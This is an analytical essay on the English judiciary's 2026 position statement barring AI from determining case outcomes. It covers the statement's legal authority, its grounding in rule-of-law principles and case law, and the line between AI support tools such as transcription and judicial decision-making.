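# Why the English judiciary's 2026 position statement rules out decisions made by AI

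## What the statement is, who issued it and whom it binds

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) is a short policy document on how judges in England and Wales may use AI. Sir Colin Birss, the judge who leads the judiciary's work on AI, issued it on 9 October 2026. Its central rule, in the first paragraph, is that the courts will adopt AI to "support but not replace judicial decision-making". Judicial decision-making means finding the facts from the evidence, applying the law to them, exercising discretion where the law allows it, and deciding the outcome. A judge may use software to transcribe a hearing or summarise a long document, but may not use it to decide who wins.

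The judiciary bases this rule on its duty to uphold the rule of law and protect the integrity of the administration of justice. Some people hold instead that only a human may ever judge, however much the technology improves, while others think machines should decide some routine cases. The statement's ability to settle that argument depends partly on its authority, which is more limited than its firm wording might suggest, because it is a policy of senior judges and does not have the force of law.

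### The judges and officials involved

AI Justice Atlas' *United Kingdom*, part of an Oxford survey of AI in the courts, explains that the country has three legal systems, one for England and Wales, one for Scotland and one for Northern Ireland. The Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, heads the judges of England and Wales. The Senior President of Tribunals heads the tribunals, which decide disputes in specialised areas such as tax, immigration and social security. Anyone who holds a judicial post, from a High Court judge to a volunteer magistrate, is a "judicial office holder".

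His Majesty's Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), not the judges, runs the courts' buildings and computer systems. It is an agency of the Ministry of Justice, the government department responsible for the courts and prisons. A separate staff of civil servants, the Judicial Office, works for the senior judges.

This arrangement often gives the government a role in the tools that judges use. Under plans from June 2026, the Ministry of Justice will run a trial of AI assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which hears the more serious criminal cases (Scottish Legal News, *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*, 2026). The assistants are meant to analyse case material, do legal research and identify cases ready for trial. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Courts: Artificial Intelligence*, judges and the ministry's civil servants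 already have secure versions of Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant.

The ministry does not claim the right to decide how judges use AI. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, said in an answer to Parliament on 30 December 2025 that the "independent judiciary have their own procedures and policies" (Parallel Parliament, *Courts*, 2025). So if judges want rules on which tools can be used in their courts and on what terms, they have to write them.

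Birss has been the lead judge for AI since 2023. According to a government press release, *Appointment of the Chancellor of the High Court* (2025), he became a barrister in 1990 and a Queen's Counsel, a senior barrister, in 2008. He took his first judicial post in 2009 as a deputy chairman of the Copyright Tribunal, joined the Court of Appeal in 2021 and became Chancellor of the High Court on 1 November 2025. Scottish Legal News, in *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (2026), says he was president of the Business and Property Division at the time of the statement. That division is the part of the High Court that hears disputes over companies, insolvency, property and patents. The title of president appears to be a newer name for the chancellor's office.

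Within a month Birss was promoted again. He succeeded Sir Geoffrey Vos as Master of the Rolls at the beginning of November 2026 and is still lead judge for AI, according to Scottish Legal News' *New master of the rolls to give Glasgow lecture on AI and legal reasoning* (2026). Vos had announced in January that he would retire on 31 October. The Master of the Rolls is head of civil justice, president of the Civil Division of the Court of Appeal and the second most senior judge in England and Wales, according to Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Master of the Rolls announces forthcoming retirement from the judiciary* (2026). The King appointed Birss on the advice of the Lord Chancellor, the minister in charge of the Ministry of Justice, after a panel led by Carr had recommended him, according to the Judicial Appointments Commission's *Appointment of Master of the Rolls and President of the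 King's Bench Division*. Carr cited his "technological and digital expertise" in Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Sir Colin Birss appointed Master of the Rolls*. The judge who issued the rule against AI decisions therefore now heads civil justice, which would cover any proposal to automate small debt claims, for example.

### A policy without legal force of its own

The statement is a policy paper, not legislation or a court ruling, so it creates no offence and gives litigants no new right to sue. Its stated scope is narrow. It "guides senior judiciary" in their work with the Judicial Office, HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice on adopting AI, and it lists training, pilots, governance, communications and transparency as the main areas of that work. On a strict reading, it does not cover even the officials in those bodies. It guides the judges who work with them, and judges cannot use a policy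 paper to give orders to a government department.

The statement's scope paragraph mentions only the leadership, but other passages apply to individual judges. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes a requirement that the responsible judicial office holder review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remain fully accountable. Probably the best way to reconcile these passages is to read the statement as setting out what senior judges must build into the tools and training they give their colleagues. Individual judges get advice directly from a separate document, the AI Guidance, which the judiciary first published in 2023.

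The statement concerns AI tools that judges use or that others use on their behalf, so it is not addressed to lawyers, litigants or witnesses. Later the same month, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, recommended that witnesses and experts declare to the court any use of AI in preparing their statements and reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). HMCTS's *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (2026) sets out the agency's own principles, which commit it to clear lines of accountability for AI systems and accessible ways for people to contest their outputs.

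Neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News reports any penalty for breaking the position statement. It has practical force because judges may use only approved tools, and a steering group under the lead AI judge must assess each new product or use before it can go ahead. A company with a system that decides cases would therefore need approval from the judiciary, whose policy excludes such systems.

That control is weaker against a single judge who pastes the papers into a public chatbot and signs whatever it produces. The losing party would have to rely on the ordinary law, for instance by appealing on the ground that the hearing was unfair. The statement could help as evidence of what senior judges regard as proper practice, but breaching it would not be enough to overturn the decision. The law firm Burges Salmon took a similar view of the AI Guidance in *Updated guidance on AI for judicial office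 holders*, saying that it is only guidance but that lawyers can expect to learn from it how the courts see AI. General statutes apply in any event, and AI Justice Atlas lists the Equality Act 2010 and the Data Protection Act 2018 among those that may limit the use of AI in court.

The same lack of legal force makes the statement easy to change. Only Parliament can amend an Act, and a Court of Appeal precedent binds the courts below until a higher court or Parliament overrides it. Senior judges can replace a position statement by publishing a new one, without a vote or a hearing, and they have undertaken to keep their approach under review. A future lead judge could therefore drop the rule against AI decisions without asking anybody outside the judiciary. Dropping it would not make such decisions lawful, because the law on who may exercise judicial power would not change. The statement also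 could not stop Parliament from letting a machine decide some class of case.

### The earlier guidance to judges

The judiciary has already revised its AI Guidance twice. A group of judges from different jurisdictions produced the first edition in December 2023, with the support of Carr, Vos, Birss and Sir Keith Lindblom, then Senior President of Tribunals. Legal Futures' *Generative AI could be useful "secondary tool", judges told* reported that the group described generative AI, which produces text or images on request, as a "potentially useful secondary tool". Lewis Silkin's *Guidance issued for judicial office holders on the use of AI* (2023), a law firm's note, highlighted the warning that AI output can be inaccurate, incomplete, misleading or biased. The judges called that edition the first step in a "proposed suite of future work", and the 2026 statement appears to be a later part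 of that suite.

The second edition, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), is dated 14 April 2025 and includes a section on Copilot Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. The third edition, which followed in October, no longer has a separate section on Copilot Chat. According to the announcement, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Judicial Guidance* (2025), the third edition has a longer glossary and more on bias in training data and on hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system presents as fact. It also includes a reminder to judges not to type private information into public AI tools, and details of where to report it if they do.

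This third edition of the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* was probably published on 31 October 2025. *Updated Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders*, by barristers at Doughty Street Chambers, gives that date for the update, and it is on the front of the copy reproduced by EIN, an information service for immigration lawyers. One copy on the judiciary's website has 8 October 2025 on its cover, which may be when the judges finished the text.

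The October 2025 guidance covers every judicial office holder for whom the Lady Chief Justice and the Senior President of Tribunals are responsible, as well as clerks, judicial assistants, legal advisers and other support staff. The position statement addresses a far smaller group, the senior judges.

The judiciary says the position statement "complements, and does not overlap with" the guidance. This is mostly fair, since the guidance advises individual judges on whether to trust a chatbot's answer, while the statement is for the people who decide whether judges should have the tool. But the two do overlap on responsibility. When the third edition of the guidance came out, Birss stressed the "personal responsibility" of judicial office holders for everything produced in their name, and the position statement a year later again makes the judge fully accountable for AI output. The statement's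 main addition to that duty is a process in which senior judges test tools, approve them and monitor their use.

### How the statement runs

The statement, which takes only a few minutes to read, opens with three paragraphs about its purpose. The first describes AI as potentially transformative for justice, sets out a "cautious but positive" approach and states the central rule. The second sets three conditions for any judicial use of AI: it must support the administration of justice, safeguard judicial independence and maintain public confidence. The third presents the document as a set of expectations for adopting, overseeing and reviewing AI tools. A paragraph on scope follows, then the core principles. The first principle ties all use of AI to the judiciary's obligation to protect the integrity of the administration of justice.

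Scottish Legal News reports that the rest of the statement covers the decisions that belong to judges alone, the duty to check AI output, the pilots, the approved tools, the steering group, training and future review. The Judicial College, which teaches judges throughout their careers, will provide the training through in-person and online sessions, written guidance and recordings.

The judiciary first piloted AI on lower-risk work, such as transcription and summaries. It also tested how reliable the tools were, how much human checking they needed and how they handled sensitive material, and it says the lessons "have shaped this statement". Neither press report gives an error rate, the number of judges who took part or the time they spent on checking. Those figures would show whether a judge can review and verify every AI output, as the statement requires, and still save time.

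## The reasons the statement gives

The rule against AI decisions is based on the position statement's first core principle, the "overarching obligation to protect the integrity of the administration of justice", and on judges' duty to uphold the rule of law. According to Scottish Legal News, the values that go with this obligation are judicial independence, impartiality, fairness, confidentiality, security and public confidence. Accountability comes from a separate requirement that a judge approve every AI output and answer for it.

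Almost everyone in the debate over AI judges, including people who favour automated decisions, wants courts to be fair and trusted. These values lead to a ban only when combined with a view of what a proper decision needs and what a machine lacks. Most of that view has to come from the general law and from Birss's speeches.

### Where the wording comes from

The obligation is nearly three years older than the statement. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary put it in the introduction to its first AI Guidance in December 2023, in a sentence limiting any use of AI "by or on behalf of the judiciary". The judiciary repeated that sentence unchanged in April and October 2025.

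None of those three versions mentions the rule of law. Birss added it in a comment that the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published with the October 2025 edition, saying that the obligation was also to "uphold the rule of law". The position statement, a year later, includes both parts of the obligation.

The sentence stating this obligation has introduced rules of different strictness. In 2023 it introduced a document with a short list of "tasks not recommended", including legal analysis, on the ground that "the current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". The October 2025 edition from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary also has a firmer passage, absent in 2023, which says that judges must always read the underlying documents and that AI tools "cannot replace direct judicial engagement with evidence". In 2026 the judges barred AI from determining outcomes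 at all. The obligation's wording hardly changed, so it cannot by itself determine where the limit is.

Parts of the obligation appear in the judges' oath, the Constitutional Reform Act 2005 and a long line of appeal cases. However, no Act of Parliament imposes it in these words, and neither the 2023 nor the October 2025 guidance cites a source for it.

### What English law asks of a decision

Section 3 of the 2005 Act requires the Lord Chancellor, other ministers and everyone else responsible for the administration of justice to uphold judicial independence. It also forbids ministers to use any special access to judges to influence particular decisions. Section 7 makes the Lady Chief Justice responsible for training and guiding judges, which is probably the best legal basis for a document like the position statement.

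A system that decided cases would put this independence at risk, because somebody has to buy, configure and update it. The Ministry of Justice already supplies much of the judges' software, and the government is a party to most immigration, tax and benefit appeals. A minister who pressed a judge to dismiss an asylum appeal would break the Act, but a ministry could get a similar result without intervening in any particular case, by choosing one version of a model because it dismissed more asylum appeals. Judges could avoid this by owning and controlling the system themselves, so the independence objection is stronger against an AI judge run by a ministry than against AI judges in general.

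Judges take on a duty of impartiality when they swear, under the Promissory Oaths Act 1868, to do right to all people according to law, "without fear or favour, affection or ill will". Since *Porter v Magill* (2001), a decision cannot stand if a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility that the tribunal was biased.

A machine has no friends and no career to protect, which counts in its favour here. But the judges' AI Guidance warns that the output of a large language model, a system that learns from text and produces text on request, will "inevitably reflect errors and biases in its training data", and an informed observer would know that. In *Future Visions of Justice*, a speech at King's College London, Birss (2024) pointed out that people are biased too. He thought a machine searching documents might not share people's habit of noticing whatever supports a theory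 they have already formed.

Fairness requires a judge to hear both sides and to decide on material that both have had a chance to answer. A language model also draws on its training data, which neither party can inspect or challenge. According to the October 2025 guidance, the models' account of the law is "often based heavily on US and historic law", so an English litigant could lose because of a rule that nobody had mentioned and that does not apply. Judges also rely on years of reading, but the parties have a fair idea of what that reading was, and a judge who privately looked up facts about a witness would risk a successful appeal.

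Open justice means that courts work in public and explain their decisions. The House of Lords established the modern principle in *Scott v Scott* (1913). In *Cape Intermediate Holdings v Dring* (2019), Lady Hale, then President of the Supreme Court, said its two main purposes were to let the public hold judges to account for their decisions and to let people understand how the system works and why courts decide as they do.

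*R v Sussex Justices* (1924), the most quoted case on the appearance of justice, explains why senior judges care how AI use looks as well as what it does. Magistrates convicted a motorcyclist of dangerous driving after retiring to consider the case with their acting clerk, whose law firm represented the other side in a civil claim against him over the same collision. The magistrates swore that they had not consulted the clerk, but the High Court quashed the conviction because justice must "manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done". An outside influence can therefore invalidate a decision even if the decision-makers ignored it, although an approved AI tool, unlike the clerk's firm, would not normally have a side in the dispute.

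Judges have never had to make all their private work public. Under the AI Guidance, they do not generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. But if an AI system decided the outcome, its internal working would be the decision itself rather than preparation for it, and the public could not follow it.

The law usually addresses that problem by requiring judges to give reasons. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* (1999), a couple sued over a valuation of the flat they had bought, and the two sides' experts disagreed about its structural condition. The trial judge preferred the defendants' experts without saying why, and the Court of Appeal ordered a new trial. Lord Justice Henry explained that the parties, especially the loser, must know why they won or lost, because otherwise the loser cannot tell whether the judge made a mistake worth appealing. He added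 that having to give reasons makes judges think more carefully, so the decision is more likely to rest on the evidence. When both sides present reasoned arguments, the judge must engage with them.

*English v Emery Reimbold & Strick* (2002) set limits on the duty to give reasons. A judge need not deal with every point, but must identify the issues that were vital to the conclusion and explain how he or she resolved them, in enough detail for an appeal court to follow. The Court of Appeal dismissed all three appeals because it could work out the trial judges' reasons from their judgments and the surrounding material. It also accepted that some decisions, including many on case management, need no reasons.

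A language model can easily write several pages that engage with every argument in a case, but it is much harder to know whether those pages describe what produced the outcome. In *The Mayflower Lecture 2025*, Dame Victoria Sharp, then President of the King's Bench Division, warned that opaque "black box" processes could undermine the values on which the law's legitimacy depends if nobody regulates them properly (Sharp, 2025). Lord Briggs (2026), a Supreme Court justice, said in a speech that he had tried ChatGPT and Google's AI and got "diametrically opposed answers" that looked equally persuasive, which suggests that a fluent explanation is a poor sign that the answer is right.

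Human reasons have some of the same weakness. A judge may reach a view on instinct and find the arguments afterwards, and an appeal court sees only the written reasons. If a text would satisfy *Flannery* when a judge writes it, it is not obvious why the same text must fail when a machine writes it, except that no judge had to concentrate on the case to write it. The duty to give reasons clearly rules out a machine verdict without reasons, but it is less clear that it rules out one with them.

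Judges are accountable for their work through the reasons they give in public, appeals and, in bad cases, discipline. A litigant generally cannot sue a judge for a wrong decision. In October 2026, for example, a High Court judge received a reprimand for taking up to 13 months to hand down five judgments, according to Legal Futures' *High Court judge reprimanded for judgment delays* (2026).

An appeal court could overturn a machine's decision as readily as a judge's, but it is less obvious who would face discipline. The official or company responsible for the system might take the blame, but neither has sworn the judicial oath or has the protection from dismissal that allows a judge to find against the government.

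### From the obligation to the ban

The argument seems to have the following steps, in order. The notes in brackets show which steps the judges state and which the reader has to supply.

1. Judges must protect the integrity of the administration of justice and uphold the rule of law. (Stated.)
2. They may use AI only in ways that are consistent with this. (Stated.)
3. The obligation covers how a court reaches a decision as well as whether the result is correct. (Implied by the list of values.)
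4. A proper decision needs someone independent and impartial to weigh the evidence, reason from the law, exercise any discretion and answer for the result. (Partly stated, in the rule that the judge remains fully accountable.)
5. An AI system cannot do that. (Supplied.)
6. AI must therefore not determine outcomes or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. (Stated, as a rule.)

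The obligation covers process as well as results. In both *Sussex Justices* and *Flannery*, the appeal judges overturned a decision without finding that it was wrong. A court that decided a case by tossing a coin would also have failed the parties, even if it reached the right answer and nobody found out.

Two of the listed values, confidentiality and security, give little reason to rule out decisions made by AI. They affect which software judges may use. Rose reports that approved tools must store their data in the UK, have business-grade data protection and have web access switched off. A system that decides cases could meet all of those conditions.

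The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that an AI system cannot do what a judge does, which does not appear in Rose's or Scottish Legal News' account of the statement. A reader could replace it with the narrower claim that the law gives judges the power to decide and no authority to pass it on. This claim does not depend on how good the technology is, so it would hold even if an AI system were the better judge. It would no longer hold if Parliament changed the law.

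### Whether better AI would change the answer

Some of the judiciary's wording suggests a temporary objection. The AI Guidance criticises the weak legal analysis of "current" chatbots, a criticism that applies less with each new release. The judges wrote it in 2023 and kept it unchanged in October 2025, although the models had improved a great deal in between. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos thought it safe to assume that machine decisions would become as reliable as human ones in many areas, probably soon.

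According to Scottish Legal News, the ban is absolute and covers even a system that never makes a mistake. It does not read like a response to unreliability, because if errors were the only concern, one would expect the statement to set a standard of accuracy that a system could one day meet.

In the 2024 speech, Birss recalled the women who classified stars at Harvard around 1900, whose job title was "computer". Machines later took over both the calculations and the title, and he asked whether the same could happen to "lawyer" and "judge". He thought not, arguing that a system of justice must have people "at the heart of it" because public trust is critical to the rule of law. He could not imagine a legal system without people as its key decision makers. His case has never depended on AI making errors either, and he said it is usually a mistake to argue that machines will never manage a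 given task.

*Seven key insights* (Lee, 2025) quotes an earlier remark by Birss that AI may one day take in far more data than a human judge can, and might then be the better decision maker. Birss did not believe that AI was anywhere near that point, but "would not like to bet against" its getting there in the fairly near future.

So the judge who issued the ban would apparently keep it, for now at least, even if a machine were more accurate. Better technology could answer the complaint about chatbots but can't refute this position. The argument for it is weaker, though. A judge's inability to imagine a court without human decision makers is mostly evidence of how people think about courts today. Public trust can also change. If litigants came to trust an automated decision more than one from a tired judge at the end of a long list, public trust would become a reason to allow automated decisions.

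Birss's most recent comment fits the narrower claim about legal authority. About a week before the statement came out, he told a conference of legal regulators that if AI ever made decisions in place of judges, "it would require some proper legislative basis to do it", according to Rose (2026), in *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*. He called legislation necessary but did not suggest it would be enough. Still, this would be an odd thing to say if he thought AI judges were always contrary to the rule of law, because an Act of Parliament would not fix that. The ban looks more like a limit on what judges will do on their own authority.

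Birss follows the same division in his own work. Once he has decided a case and finished the judgment, he gives it to the judiciary's secure version of Copilot and asks it to find internal inconsistencies. In *Judging AI*, the legal journalist Rozenberg quotes him as saying, "What I choose to do with the proposals is up to me." Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026) reports that he hinted that having AI write rulings from scratch would be a step too far.

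The 2024 speech also describes a computer in the English courts that already makes one kind of binding order, which complicates the ban. In the online system for money claims, a defendant who admits a debt can ask for time to pay and fill in a form about their finances. The computer then uses a formula to set the instalments. Court staff used to do this on paper, with no discretion, but different offices were accidentally using two slightly different formulas. When the rule committee put the process online, it chose one formula and published it in the rules. Anyone unhappy with the order can apply to a judge, who can reconsider the matter from the start. Birss said that, as far as he knew, the system had caused no difficulty and attracted very little comment.

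The guidance defines AI as computer systems that perform "tasks normally requiring human intelligence". Read literally, that might include a program that took over a calculation from court staff, but the senior judges are very unlikely to have meant to abolish it. Their obligation must therefore allow some orders that no judge has made, at least where the debtor admits the debt, the formula requires no judgment and can be read by anyone, and a judge is available afterwards.

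A language model deciding a disputed claim would have only the last of those features. The rule committee could publish the instalment formula as an annex to a rule, and Birss said that going digital had made the process more transparent. Publishing a language model's billions of numerical settings would not make its decisions transparent in the same way, because a losing party could learn nothing from them.

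The judges have promised to keep their approach under review as the technology develops and as pilots and everyday use reveal new risks or reasons for change. This makes the ban provisional only in a weak sense, because the promise is standard wording that predates the ban. Lewis Silkin recorded much the same promise in December 2023. Revisions since then have, if anything, tightened what the judiciary expects of judges when they make decisions, as the passage on reading the underlying documents shows.

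The pilots are also unlikely to produce evidence that would lead the judges to drop the ban, because they test AI on support work such as redacting documents and building chronologies. Good results would show that AI can be trusted with more support work, but would reveal little about whether it could weigh the evidence of two conflicting witnesses. Testing that would require running a system alongside judges on real or past cases and comparing the outcomes, and neither press report mentions a plan to do so.

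### Delay and the same obligation

Slow justice can damage what the judges want to protect. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to a hearing "within a reasonable time". Lord Bingham, the former senior law lord, wrote in *The Rule of Law* (2010) that the rule of law requires the state to provide a way of resolving civil disputes without prohibitive cost or inordinate delay. In *Goose v Wilson Sandford* (1998), where the trial judge had taken 20 months to give judgment, the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial. It said such conduct weakened public confidence in the whole judicial process and, left unchecked, would be "subversive of the rule of law".

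The judiciary now argues for keeping AI out of decisions in almost those terms. Yet speed is not among the values that Scottish Legal News lists. If the integrity of justice includes deciding cases in reasonable time, the obligation gives reasons both for and against AI decisions, and a ban has a drawback that the judges should weigh.

Lord Briggs expects a big increase in the number of claims, and warned that it would improve access to justice only if the courts can decide them within a reasonable time. He contrasted that with the Crown Court, where new criminal cases join an "ever-increasing backlog". In another speech, Briggs (2026) recalled that in his official review of the civil courts ten years earlier, he had identified very poor access to justice for small and moderate claims as the system's main weakness. According to Burges Salmon's *AI and the civil justice system*, he regards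 it as "inevitable" that AI will have to help judges and court staff get through more work.

None of this defeats the ban outright, because the ban still allows AI to support judges. If the time goes on transcribing, sorting and reading, that support may be enough. If it goes on hearing evidence and deciding, support will help much less, and the duty to check every output will use up part of the time saved. Overdue judgments fall somewhere between the two, because the judge has heard the case but still needs time to write. AI drafting would save the most time here, but this is also where Birss is most reluctant to use it.

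A government can also shorten delays by paying for more judges and courtrooms, and the 2005 Act requires the Lord Chancellor to have regard to the judges' need for the support necessary to do their work. While more funding is a realistic prospect, delay is a weak reason to let a machine decide cases. It becomes a stronger reason if governments keep failing to provide the money, because the alternative to an automated decision may then be no decision. For example, a tradesman who writes off a £600 debt because the hearing is a year away also goes without an independent, impartial and reasoned judgment.

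## Where the line runs between AI support and judicial decision-making

According to Scottish Legal News, the position statement bars AI from determining the outcome of a case or displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion. It allows other uses in principle, if a judge checks the output and senior judges have approved the tool.

In an invented case, Anna Reid pays a builder, Tom Marsh, to put a new flat roof on her kitchen. It leaks the following winter, so she pays another firm £4,000 to repair it and sues Marsh for the money in the County Court. A district judge will hear the claim under the simplified procedure for small claims. Reid says that Marsh sealed the roof badly and refused to come back when she phoned him about the leak. Marsh blames an old skylight that Reid had insisted on keeping, and says she never phoned.

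### What AI may not do

Software that read the papers and entered judgment for Reid would determine the outcome. Software whose orders a judge had agreed in advance to sign would probably do so too, because the judge's signature would not affect the outcome.

Assessing the evidence means deciding what to believe and how much weight to give it. Reid's phone bill might show a 40-second call to Marsh's number in January. That fits her story, but the call could also have gone to voicemail, and the judge has to hear both Reid and Marsh before deciding which explanation to accept. A program that rated Reid's account as 70% likely to be true would be doing this part of the judge's job.

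Judicial reasoning is how a judge gets from the facts and the law to a result. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a trader to do the work with reasonable care and skill, so the judge must work out what a careful roofer would have done about an old skylight and explain why Marsh did or did not meet that standard. If an AI system works that out and the judge copies the answer, the system's reasoning has replaced the judge's, even if the judge would have reached the same answer alone.

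A judge exercises discretion where the law allows more than one proper answer. Suppose Marsh sends in photographs of the skylight two days before the hearing, long after the deadline. The judge could admit them, refuse them or postpone the hearing, and two sensible judges might choose differently without either being wrong. It is therefore hard to define accuracy for a machine making this decision, because there is no single correct answer to compare its output with.

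"Displace" is harder to apply than "determine". There are many degrees between getting help from an AI, as when a judge asks for the arguments about the skylight, thinks them over and rejects half, and letting it do the reasoning, as when a judge adopts its first answer. One possible test is whether the judge could defend the conclusion against the losing side's best argument without going back to the AI's text. The test is imperfect because an intelligent person can usually find reasons for a view that came from somewhere else.

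Other public bodies describe the line differently. In June 2026 HMCTS wrote that AI may in future "assist with certain aspects of judicial decision-making" but will not replace the judge's role in "final determinations". That is looser than the position statement, because it reserves only the last step for the judge and would seem to allow a program to score Reid's evidence as long as a judge made the order. The Ministry of Justice was stricter when it announced its AI assistants for the Crown Court, stressing that AI would play no role in judicial decision-making, as Scottish Legal News reported. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), an evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, a research charity, reports that Scotland's courts service is neither using nor considering AI for any form of judicial decision-making.

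The judges' own version came last, in October, and is the one they control. It probably rules out some of what HMCTS had left open. In June, the Law Gazette had quoted Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, putting the idea more simply. She wanted "AI doing the laundry so that judges can do the art".

### What the judges have tried out

Rose lists the pilots as summarisation, transcription, redaction, writing in accessible language, administrative and leadership tasks, building chronologies, and document analysis. Most of these put existing material into a more convenient form. Redaction removes names and other private details from a document. A chronology is a dated list of events, which in Reid's case would run from Marsh's quotation to the second firm's invoice. The leadership tasks are the management work of senior judges, who run courts as well as hearing cases.

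Document analysis is the vaguest item. It could mean searching the file for every page that mentions the skylight. It could also mean comparing Reid's witness statement with her emails and reporting where they conflict, which is much closer to assessing evidence.

In *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), a speech to City of London solicitors in April, Birss said that judges use AI to help prepare anonymous versions of judgments, especially in family cases. The judge writes the judgment as usual, the software suggests what to take out, and the judge accepts or rejects each suggestion. Some judges told him that the software had found combinations of details that could identify a person when no single detail would. A village, a rare illness and a child's age might together identify someone. He also said that Copilot had transformed his ability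 to find things in old emails and files.

Transcription is the form of AI support that has gone furthest. HMCTS finished testing it in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, the tribunal that hears asylum appeals, at the start of 2025, according to Solicitor News. The UK government's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, a press release of June 2026, still described the tool there as a trial. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, a progress report with figures up to mid-September, says "Judicial Transcribe" is now used throughout the chamber.

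This tool transcribes oral evidence and argument and turns them into structured case notes, which involves choosing what to include. A judge who writes the decision from those notes depends on these choices as well as on the accuracy of the transcript.

The judges used the pilots partly to test the tools' reliability and the need for human checking, but the public has seen very little of the results. Solicitor News reports that ministers described the 2025 transcription tests as showing "strong accuracy", without giving a figure. The Justice AI Unit, a team in the Ministry of Justice, lists "pilot signals" from the same chamber, such as less note-taking by hand and faster document preparation, also without figures. In *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, a written answer from March, the justice minister Sarah Sackman (2026) said the department had not published an estimate of how much time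 AI transcription of hearings would save, and that the main reason for transcribing hearings was to make justice more open.

Government departments use a public register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, to explain what their algorithms do and how they use them. Judicial Transcribe is in national use, but the Ministry of Justice says its entry is still "in progress". Sargeant mapped 45 tools in use or in development across the justice system and found public evaluations of only a small minority. Evaluations tended to rely on staff's own estimates of time saved, and no study looked at the effect on people whose cases had gone through an AI-assisted process.

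For a judge, an overall accuracy rate would be less useful than knowing which words a tool gets wrong. "I did call him" and "I didn't call him" differ by one short syllable, and in Reid's case a good deal of money depends on the difference. Many immigration hearings also use interpreters, which makes transcription harder. According to the UK government, a separate study will test whether the ministry's own software can meet the accuracy standards for official Crown Court transcripts, which contractors now produce. The ministry evidently does not think the tribunal results settle that question.

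Some of the AI work in the courts involves scheduling. The June press release says judges plan to use a tool that identifies cases ready for trial and groups similar hearings, and the Ministry of Justice is piloting data-driven scheduling at selected criminal courts. Carr suggested to the Law Gazette that AI might eventually predict which cases will "crack", meaning they end without a full trial, usually because the defendant pleads guilty. She pointed out that good listing officers, the staff who fix court dates, already make such predictions.

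In England, judges are formally responsible for deciding when a court hears a case, though staff do most of the work. If the court gives the least secure dates to cases where a program predicts a guilty plea, a defendant who wants a trial may wait longer because of that prediction. The prediction looks like support because it has no bearing on whether he is guilty, but whether it displaces a judge's discretion depends on how readily the judge or listing officer can see and overrule it.

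### The conditions on permitted uses

The judge must review every AI output by reading it, verify it by checking it against the source, and approve it by accepting it as their own. A clerk can produce a chronology, but the judge must still take all three steps and is responsible for any mistake.

Verifying takes the most time. To verify every word of a two-hour hearing, a judge would have to spend another two hours with the recording. Omissions are especially slow to find, because a judge can check each line of a chronology against the file quite quickly but must read the whole file to find out what the chronology has left out. The pilots cover the "degree of human checking required", which suggests that senior judges expect it to vary from task to task, but the rule as Rose quotes it does not allow for this. Sargeant found no UK evaluation of whether judges who do check catch the errors.

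The conditions for approved tools are mostly about data. Besides storage in the UK, they include "enterprise data protection", which generally means business terms that stop the supplier from training its models on what customers type in. Switching off web access stops details of a case from leaking out in a search query. It also keeps the tool from bringing in material that neither side has seen, such as a newspaper article about Marsh's earlier customers. But a model that cannot go online may miss an amendment Parliament made to an Act last month, unless somebody connects it to a legal database.

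The approved-tools rule seems to tighten the AI Guidance of October 2025. In that guidance, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges to turn off a public chatbot's chat history if they can, which suggests that they may use public chatbots. In April, Birss summarised the guidance as leaving the decision to the individual judge, who should be sure that the system is secure. If the district judge in Reid's case asked the public version of ChatGPT how roofers normally seal a skylight, and said nothing about the parties, that would arguably comply with the guidance. But it would break the rule in the position statement if the question were part of the judge's work on the case.

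Judges already have an approved AI assistant, Copilot Chat. They have had access to it through eJudiciary, their online system, since April 2025, according to Sargeant. It reached all judicial devices in a routine software update, and what judges enter stays private as long as they are logged into their eJudiciary accounts, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issues refreshed guidance on use of AI*. The government carried out a data protection impact assessment, a review of the risks to personal information, according to a minister's answer published on Parallel Parliament. By April 2026 there was also a second secure system, which HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice had developed in-house.

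Copilot is a general-purpose assistant, which limits what approving it can achieve. It can summarise Reid's statement for a judge, and it can just as easily answer who should win. Data protection and a disabled web connection do not stop a judge from asking that question, so whether Copilot is used for support or for decision-making depends almost entirely on what the judge types.

Sargeant also cites research suggesting that models built for legal work are more reliable on UK legal tasks than general-purpose ones. In her view, commercial availability appears to have shaped the choice of tools more than evidence about which designs work best. A tool that could only build chronologies would be easier to keep out of judicial decision-making, although judges would then need several tools to do the jobs that Copilot does alone.

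The steering group must clear each new product or use. It assesses the legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues, and gives people a route for raising concerns. Because the group reviews new uses as well as new products, approving a tool for summarising does not automatically cover using it to suggest damages. But software companies constantly add features to products their customers already have. Copilot Chat reached judges that way, so the group will have to watch updates as closely as new purchases.

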